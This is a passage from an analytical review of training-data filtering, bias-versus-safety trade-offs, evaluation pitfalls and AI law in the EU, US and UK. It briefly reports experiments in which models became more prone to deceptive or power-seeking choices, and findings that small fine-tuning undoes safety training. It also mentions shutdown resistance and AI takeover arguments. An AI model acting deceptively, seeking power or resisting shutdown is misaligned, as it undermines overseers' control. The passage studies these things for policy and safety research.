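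Removing discussion of AI could also remove criticism of it. The word list targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. A filter like this would probably delete many pages about harm done by AI, such as a news report about police arresting the wrong man because of a facial recognition error or a study of discrimination by hiring software, leaving the model less able to help journalists, regulators and people harmed by AI systems.

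The amount of AI criticism the filter removed is unknown, but outsiders can find out because the researchers released the filtered corpora and the models. An auditor could count the missing reports of AI discrimination, then ask the filtered and unfiltered models about well-documented cases. Removing this criticism may be unnecessary, since adding examples of good AI behaviour worked about equally well with and without the filter. The added documents need checking too, because a model trained on millions of documents about admirable AI systems might play down the faults of real ones.

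### When training for one goal affects another

Post-training can also help with one goal and hinder another. In an early systematic test, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training. They used a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the trained models with the originals.

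Toxicity hardly changed. The models became better at recognising immoral actions, missing about 39% of them on average, compared with 57% before. But they agreed with over 80% of stereotyped statements, up from less than 40%. Accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by a quarter, and leaks of private information rose by 12%.

The bias score was the share of 1,152 stereotyped statements that the model agreed with. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suspect that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users in general, which could help explain the rise in bias. The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics. All 983 actions in that test were wrong, and the model had to say whether each was against human morality, so a model that always said yes would have got a perfect score.

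Adding opposite statements to the bias test and innocent actions to the ethics test would distinguish prejudice and moral judgement from a tendency to agree. This control matters more today than the study's exact figures, which come from old models and from preference data collected without stereotypes in mind.

Newer evidence also suggests that safety and fairness don't reliably change together. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four model families on harmless conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of parameters. They tested 235 of the resulting models on eleven kinds of safety hazard and nine kinds of social bias. Fine-tuning changed both safety and fairness, but models that became safer did not reliably become fairer.

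The results also depended on the method and the starting model. Methods that insert small trainable parts into the network were generally safer than those that learn a special prompt, and safety fell most in the Gemma models. Averages sometimes hid problems with particular subjects, such as child abuse, or particular groups, such as people of a certain nationality or sexual orientation. Taraghi and colleagues were not trying to make the models safer or less biased, so they measured accidental changes rather than the effect of pursuing either goal.

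*Alignment Pretraining* gives a more direct example of toxicity and misaligned behaviour changing separately. The safety data used in post-training taught the models to handle toxicity and dangerous requests. After this post-training, the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI became more likely to choose deceptive or power-seeking actions. The increase was small but appeared in several variants of the experiment. The researchers attribute it to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. The result suggests that teaching a model to refuse to write insults or answer questions about weapons won't necessarily stop it from resisting shutdown.

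Evidence on whether bias training affects frontier risk is harder to find. A developer who trains a model to avoid stereotypes should test whether it still refuses dangerous requests and whether it has started refusing harmless questions about particular groups. Trying to reduce one bias may also affect others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) is about this kind of spillover. It cites *Aligned but Blind*, which, according to its subtitle, shows that alignment increases implicit bias by reducing awareness of race.

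Stanford HAI's AI Index makes a stronger claim, that safety, fairness and privacy are "at odds with one another", but it relies on three narrow studies. In one study of image classifiers trained on faces, adding noise to protect privacy reduced fairness and accuracy, while training on more varied images improved several measures with only minor losses elsewhere. Another study compared eleven language models on accuracy, robustness and avoiding toxicity, and found that no single model was best at all three. Different companies built those models in different ways, so the comparison can't show that improving one quality caused another to decline.

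The third study found that privacy noise did more damage to hospitals with little data when several institutions trained a model together. None of the three tested whether cleaning text for toxicity or bias affects dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The AI Index has better support for its statement that the field has no shared framework for measuring such trade-offs.

### Telling a real gain from general ability

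A model can also score better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting such an improvement as progress in safety. To detect it, they first combine each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best captures how the models differ. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test scores.

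They then calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety test. It compares the models' rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table gives an invented example with five models, where 5 is the best rank.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
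|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Test A ranks the models almost exactly as a test of general ability would, so a developer could improve the score just by training a larger model. Test B measures something other than general ability, but it might still be a bad test, as Ren and colleagues warn, because a low correlation with general ability doesn't show whether a test is good.

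The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low. MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge whether answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. MT-Bench's correlation was higher than the 67.5% average between different capability tests, so a better MT-Bench score is weak evidence that a model has become safer as well as more capable.

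To judge one new model, an assessor can compare its safety score with what its capability would predict. Suppose that earlier models follow the line

expected safety score = 50 + 5 × capability score

A new model with a capability score of 3 has a predicted safety score of 65. If it scores 67, most of its lead over older, weaker models comes from general ability. A weaker model with a capability score of 1 has a predicted safety score of 55. If it scores 63, it is safer than its capability would predict, even though its score is lower than the stronger model's. The assessor should also check how far earlier models' scores were from the line, because an 8-point difference means little if differences of 10 points were common.

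A filter that damages the whole model will make it look safer on tests of hazardous knowledge, because more capable models usually know more dangerous biology. Assessors therefore need to compare models of similar general ability.

The large gain in *Alignment Pretraining* passes this check. The model given good examples throughout training averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability after post-training, against 49% for the unfiltered model, so greater ability can't explain its better behaviour. Lost ability can't easily explain it either, because a model that guessed would choose the bad action about half the time.

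Running so many tests also produces false alarms. If an assessor checks 20 categories, as Taraghi and colleagues did, and treats each result as significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the categories are independent, which they rarely are, but the risk is still considerable. The assessor should name the most important comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result with new questions. Repeating the training would be even better, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. But each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time to train, so developers will often have to rely on one training run. They should therefore be cautious about changing a filter because of a difference of a few points.

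## Finding out which choices the law leaves open

An assessor has to know what the law requires or forbids before comparing filtering plans, because a plan that breaches a legal duty is ruled out however well it scores in tests. If a statute forbids keeping certain material, a developer has no reason to measure the benefit of keeping it.

The clearest legal limit is on sexual images of children. Possessing them is a crime across Europe and the United States, so no developer may keep them in a training set, even if a model trained on them would be easier to control afterwards. For lawful material such as abusive language, pornography and virology papers, legislators have mostly left the choice of training data to the developer and regulated outcomes instead, such as what a model helps people do or how a product built on it treats job applicants.

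Rules on weapons and loss of control mostly apply to the company that trains the model, while rules on discrimination mostly apply to the company that uses it to make decisions about people.

### What the EU requires of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for the products built on them. Since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider (the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market) has had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts providers of most open-source models from the documentation but not from the summary. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers describe in general terms how they removed illegal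 content. They don't have to give filtering thresholds or flag rates, so an auditor would learn little from the summary.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if the models' weights are open. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

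Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission. Its chairs and vice-chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. But a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, under the second paragraph of the article as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Signing doesn't settle the matter either. A recital to the July 2026 law amending the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), notes that the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. (This law is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.)

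The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), published by the European Commission, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as monitoring inputs and outputs, so a signatory can choose a different measure. The chapter also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If hazard filters become standard for open-weight models, a provider that releases such a model without one may have to explain why, which would narrow the provider's choice without any amendment to the law.

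### How discrimination left the compulsory list

In the first draft of the Code, written for the European Commission in November 2024, the drafters listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. They moved it to an optional list in the third draft, in March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

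The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that Recital 110 of the Act explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT's joint letter to the responsible Commission vice-president, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), also protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, complained that the text was moving away from the Act's protection of fundamental rights. The Act's lead negotiators also wrote to the Commission.

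In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face welcomed parts of the draft but criticized it for enshrining two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency. The company was worried about what this would mean for smaller developers.

According to the critics in Tech Policy Press, the drafters answered that risks to human rights are not among the main risks arising from "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. CDT called the drafters' reading narrow because it requires a causal link between such capabilities and the harm.

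The drafters can point to the word "specific" in the definition. Useful help with a pathogen plainly depends on a model's capability, whereas a weak model can reject an applicant because of her name, and a stronger one isn't necessarily any worse. Critics can cite the definition's references to reach and fundamental rights, since one popular model can repeat the same prejudice in thousands of companies, which no single biased manager could do. Recital 110 also makes it hard to argue that legislators had only weapons and runaway systems in mind, though a recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself.

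The drafters made some concessions in the final Code of July 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the same four risks but are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise says that signatories have to start from a list of risk types in the Code's first appendix. A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude without a full assessment that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, which it can't do for biological weapons.

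This gives a developer a legal reason to work on a hazard filter, but a much weaker one to check a toxicity filter for mistakes about dialect, at least until someone uses the model for a regulated purpose.

### What changes when the model is used for hiring

The Act's main duties on bias concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and to identify gaps in the data.

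Article 10 lists cleaning among the operations that the provider has to govern. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including of the people customers will use it on. A filter that deletes much of the writing in a minority dialect could leave the data unrepresentative of that dialect's speakers. Because the test depends on the system's purpose, this gap might matter in a tool that reads cover letters but not in one that checks the wiring of a lift.

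The duty falls on the provider of the hiring tool, which may have downloaded the model and never seen its training data. Article 10 doesn't specify how far this company has to investigate someone else's pretraining data. It does allow several data sets to meet the standard in combination, so the company might be able to fill a gap with its own fine-tuning data, provided it knows the gap exists.

The Omnibus addresses this in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaches can now lead to fines. It is unclear how a developer can reach a written agreement with strangers who download its model. Licence terms might be enough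 if the developer also publishes an account of its filters and their flag rates, but no regulator appears to have confirmed this.

None of these duties is urgent. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting Article 10, though ordinary discrimination law would apply throughout.

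### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check whether a filter over-flags gay men or Roma people, a developer may need to know who in the corpus is gay or Roma. EU law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, who could use the data to find and correct bias.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked for such use to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and strong safeguards. Legislators adopted that standard in the new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

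The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must secure the sensitive data, restrict and document access to it, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must not give other parties access to the data, which could obstruct an audit that relies on outside readers from the groups concerned. A data protection lawyer would need to advise on whether a contractor working under the developer's control counts as another party. An audit that compares pages by country or website may avoid the problem.

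For a general-purpose model, Article 4a only gives permission. The Omnibus states that this part of the article doesn't create any obligation to look for bias. A developer that chooses not to audit its filters therefore breaks no rule in Article 4a, though it can no longer cite the narrowness of the AI Act's exception as its reason.

### A ban that mentions data cleaning

The Omnibus comes closest to requiring a filter in its new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the law if the system is meant to generate such material, or if its safeguards are inadequate and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification".

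A recital lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training, output controls and abuse detection. Developers of image models may therefore prefer to remove a lot of nudity from their training data. When OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, it also lost many pictures of women. The ban doesn't require such removal, and the legislators say the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

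For open-weight models, what the law requires depends heavily on what counts as a significant modification. O'Brien and colleagues reported that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had undone earlier post-training safeguards in language models. If a regulator considered that amount of fine-tuning insignificant, refusal training alone might not satisfy the law, and companies would find it harder to avoid cleaning the data. Under the recital, regulators should take the release strategy into account, so they may also expect less of a company that can't correct copies it has released. These bans largely don't cover models that produce only text.

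### American law: catastrophes in one statute, discrimination in another

American states have separated the two subjects more sharply. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyber-attack or other serious crime autonomously, or evading control, so discrimination doesn't count, however many people it affects.

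SB 53 doesn't require developers to filter anything, but it allows penalties for developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. A published promise to filter out hazardous biology is therefore binding until the developer publishes a revised framework and explains the changes. Anyone releasing a large model also has reason to check New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 for which harms they cover and whether they make promises about training data enforceable.

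Colorado went furthest on bias but later scaled back its law. The original 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, with annual impact assessments and a duty to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions" about people.

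Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC regrets the loss of important safety and testing requirements. Critics of the old law had said it would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies still have to make disclosures and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and their customers also can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Model developers therefore have some reason to care about bias in their customers' products, but no duty to test for it.

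Other states still regulate discriminatory results directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in hiring, promotion and similar decisions. An employer can break such a rule unintentionally, so it may want evidence about the model's training data even though the rule doesn't mention that data.

Federal policy has moved against some work on bias. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. It covers federal purchases but not private sales.

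A second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. Colorado's rewrite of its law leaves out the bias audits and a diversity provision that the department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

A developer could therefore face pressure from both sides over the same adjustment. It can easily defend restoring dialect text that a filter removed by mistake, on grounds of accuracy. Training a model to describe half of all chief executives as women, whatever the true share, is closer to what the order forbids. Many corrections fall between these two examples, and a developer that wants federal contracts will have to record why it made each one.

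### The United Kingdom changes a name

The government presented its renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 as a reset that would strengthen national security (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025), though it looked like a legal decision about bias. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the government said the institute would focus on understanding the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications.

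Ministers also denied that much had changed. The Independent reported Kyle's insistence that the institute's work "won't change", and Fortune quoted its chair, Ian Hogarth, saying it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned, and other experts saw a turn from safety to national security. Both accounts are partly right. The institute had worked on weapons and cyber-attacks from early on, but the prime minister had included bias in its remit in 2023, and the 2025 statement removed it.

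The change has no direct legal effect on a developer choosing filters, because the institute does research and can't order anyone to clean training data. The Equality Act 2010 still protects people from direct and indirect discrimination by automated systems, as the ICO, the data protection regulator, explains in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*. Data protection law adds a separate duty to use personal data fairly, and complying with one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

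### One developer and one open-weight model

Suppose a company trains a text-only model with 200 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens and plans to publish the weights in Europe and America. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. So the company has to assess the risk of biological misuse under EU law but has no duties under SB 53.

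A model's original provider can't count on passing its duties to whoever alters the model. People who fine-tune a model become its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, as in the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, would use about 0.0025% of that compute. The original provider's assessment should therefore allow for such attacks.

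The table assumes that the company signs the Code and that another firm builds a hiring tool on the model.

| Choice | Required | Forbidden | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text in the corpus | A public summary of the training content (EU) | Keeping illegal material | Whether to keep, delete, rewrite or penalise lawful abuse |
| Hazardous biology | Assessing and mitigating the risk (EU) | Going ahead while the assessed risk is unacceptable (Code) | Whether to filter, how, and at what threshold |
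| Over-flagging by either filter | Considering risks to fundamental rights (Code) | No specific ban | Whether to audit, for which groups, and what gap to accept |
| Sensitive data in an audit | Strict necessity, security, records and deletion (EU) | Access by other parties (EU) | Whether to collect such data at all |
| Hiring tool in the EU, launched after 2 December 2027 | Examining the data for bias, and a written agreement with the model's developer | Unlawful discrimination, already today | How much about the corpus the developer discloses |
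| Hiring tool in Colorado from 1 January 2027 | Disclosures and records | Shifting responsibility for discrimination by contract | Whether to test for bias in advance |
| Hiring tool in the UK | Fair use of personal data | Direct and indirect discrimination | How to show that the tool doesn't discriminate |
| Sale to a US federal agency | Meeting the neutrality principles | Deliberately building in ideological judgements | Which corrections for bias count as ideological |

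The company has less freedom over hazardous biology than the last column suggests. Because the weights will be open, it can't rely on monitoring or refusal training. If its assessment finds a serious biological risk, it must use a hazard filter, use some other safeguard that withstands retraining, or not publish the weights. The law would still let the company choose the filter's threshold, which determines how many harmless pages about disease the filter removes.

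## Checking whether the two agendas compete for money, staff and attention

Because the law leaves most filtering choices to the developer, a company can do one kind of work thoroughly and neglect the other. People who worry about this often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that money and staff for frontier risk come out of the budget for bias and toxicity, or the reverse. The second is that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about harms that are already happening. The third is that researchers on the two subjects form separate camps.

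Each of these three claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. An auditor could test the spending claim by comparing payrolls, grants and training-run schedules from before and after one kind of work grew. Experiments can show how talk of catastrophe affects individuals, but only records of news coverage, hearings and laws can show how it affects institutions. Co-authorship records can show whether researchers work in separate camps.

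### What filtering and labelling cost

The day and a half of filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, on 80 H100 chips, comes to

80 × 1.5 × 24 = 2,880 chip-hours

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a ten-hour attack costs $50, which implies a price of $5 per chip-hour. At that price, the run cost about $14,400.

The better-known figure, 0.83% of training compute, is measured in arithmetic operations. The breakdown by O'Brien and colleagues shows that it covers the whole pipeline in its most compute-intensive version.

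| Step | Operations | Share of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web pages with a large language model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Writing synthetic examples with a language model | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Filtering the corpus | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 29% |

Filtering the corpus took only about 0.25% as many operations as training the model, but this seems to understate the chip time. *Alignment Pretraining* reported about 20,000 chip-hours for a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. If the chips were comparable, filtering used about 14% as much chip time as training one model. The chips may have spent much of the filtering run waiting for data. One filtered corpus can be used to train several models, so the developer can spread this chip time across them.

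Filtering's share of the cost also falls as models grow, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the size of the model. If chip time rises in proportion, the company in the legal example, with 200 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, would need about 63,000 chip-hours ($310,000) for filtering and 12.6 million ($63 million) for training. Filtering would then add about 0.5% to the cost of training, too little to justify cutting other budgets.

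Expert labels cost more than the computing for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate assumes that someone has already labelled examples of the text to remove. The expert-written datasets and tests they relied on reportedly cost over $200,000, about 14 times the estimated cost of their filtering run. That sum also covers cybersecurity work, so the biology labels alone would have cost less.

Language models can reduce the number of documents that experts need to label. Of the 198,184 documents used to train the classifier, 74,272 (37%) came from the expert-curated collections. The rest were papers that language models had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, or web pages that they had labelled. A developer who wants to filter out material about a hazard that no expert has labelled has to pay experts to label some first.

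Toxicity labels are cheaper, partly because the workers who produce them are poorly paid and treated. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender say that gig workers and contractors do this repetitive and often traumatic work while their pay and conditions keep getting worse. Cheap labels can also be inaccurate, as shown by crowdworkers' mistakes in labelling African American English.

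Better readers would not cost much by a large developer's standards. Suppose an audit covers ten groups and 500 flagged texts from each, and two readers from the relevant group spend two minutes on every text:

10 × 500 × 2 × 2 = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours

At a hypothetical $60 an hour, the reading would cost $20,000. Recruiting the readers may be harder than paying them. But the two efforts rarely need the same experts, because few people can both judge the readers' dialects and label virology papers.

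The two agendas do need the same engineers, who maintain the data pipeline, and the same managers, who decide what to test. Both also need training runs to test their filters. Training one more model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $100,000 at the rate above, more than the filtering run and the hypothetical audit together. A company that will pay for only one comparison has to choose which filter to test.

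Sharing the runs eases this conflict. The company could train one model without filters, one with the toxicity filter and one with the hazard filter, so that both teams compare their results with the same unfiltered model. A fourth model with both filters would show whether one filter changes the effect of the other.

### What companies publish about their priorities

Payroll records would be the best evidence on staff, but outsiders usually have to rely on published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the research output of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The researchers collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The same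 model sorted these papers into eight subjects.

Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. By the end of the period, according to Strauss and colleagues, only academic researchers were working on ethics and bias. This shift may not be the displacement that critics fear, even though it looks like it, because alignment is a much wider category than frontier risk. It includes most of post-training, which makes a chatbot useful and polite as well as safe. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to commercial incentives, because a company rushing to sell a product has little reason to publicise the harm the product does once people use it.

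Papers are also an imperfect measure of staff time. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves, and a team that corrects bias in a product may never publish. Strauss and colleagues may also have missed some of Meta's work, since they did not collect papers from its website by hand. The study therefore supports the claim that companies publish less about bias more strongly than the claim that they do less work on it.

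An auditor with access to a company's records could also compare staffing across its teams. Suppose the biosecurity team grew from 10 people to 20 while the fairness team shrank from 10 to 6. If unrelated teams, such as accessibility, also lost 40% of their staff, general cuts would explain the fairness team's losses better than competition with biosecurity would. If only the fairness team shrank, the auditor should look for posts transferred to biosecurity and for memos explaining the cut. The same comparison would work for a charity or government agency that funds both kinds of work.

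### The case that catastrophe displaces present harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

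They argue that harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems. Their examples are worker exploitation and data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They complain that the letter dealt with none of these and instead directed attention to the hypothetical risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". They associate such risks with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future.

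They argue that talk of digital minds does harm even if it draws no attention away from bias. They say it exaggerates what the systems can do, which leads people to trust the output too readily, and makes the machine seem responsible for harm when the company that built it should answer for it. They want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also want the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

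Hanna and Bender also think corporate research reports misdirect regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios. Bender has since made a similar argument to the BBC, saying that companies' warnings direct attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

### The replies

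Häggström, a mathematician who says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, thinks the central question is whether the catastrophic risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as some critics call it, money spent on reducing it is wasted whatever happens to the budget for bias, but if it is real, advice to stop discussing it is dangerous. He argues that machines could become much better than people at the skills needed to take control, possibly within years, and that nobody has a convincing plan for giving them suitable goals. He admits this is not a proof but thinks the case is strong enough that it would be foolish to ignore.

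He also found the quarrel more one-sided than he had expected. Calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers mostly object to being told to keep quiet. The critics may still be right, since a group losing attention has more reason to complain.

On attention, Häggström's main point is that the total need not be fixed. The coverage that bias receives is its share of all coverage of AI's harms multiplied by the total. If its share falls from 50% to 40%, bias still breaks even when the total grows by

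0.50 / 0.40 − 1 = 25%.

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year about harm from AI, 50 of them on bias. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it prints 200 a year, 80 of them on bias. Häggström could truthfully say that bias gained 30 articles, though a critic could point out that its share of the coverage fell from 50% to 40%. The number of articles matters more for informing readers, but the share matters more in a parliamentary committee, which has the same number of sitting days every year.

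Häggström describes a comparison of several measures of attention and resources before and after the open letters of spring 2023. It showed that AI ethics had clearly gained by the end of the year. He accepts that this doesn't establish what caused the gain. ChatGPT had been released to the public a few months before the letters, and its popularity could have increased interest in every kind of harm.

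*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point by splitting the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, that then distracts people from current harms. The paper questions both steps and suggests that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then increased worry about extinction. However, it grants that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation.

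A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both. This is a fair answer to someone who dismisses catastrophic risk altogether, but it doesn't help a funder with one grant choose between two good applications.

These replies address the competition for attention better than they address DAIR's complaint about responsibility. But that complaint is stronger against talk of runaway machines than against hazard filters. A developer who filters out text about biological weapons assumes that people will misuse the product and that its maker should make that harder, which fits DAIR's view of accountability.

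### What warnings do to people's concerns

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

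Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential threats, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

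The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are P-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
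| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

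The drop of 0.42 points in the last row is the only sign of distraction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. But half the participants in May were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas the June participants were all American and rated every statement. The warnings might therefore reduce concern in some settings, though probably not by much.

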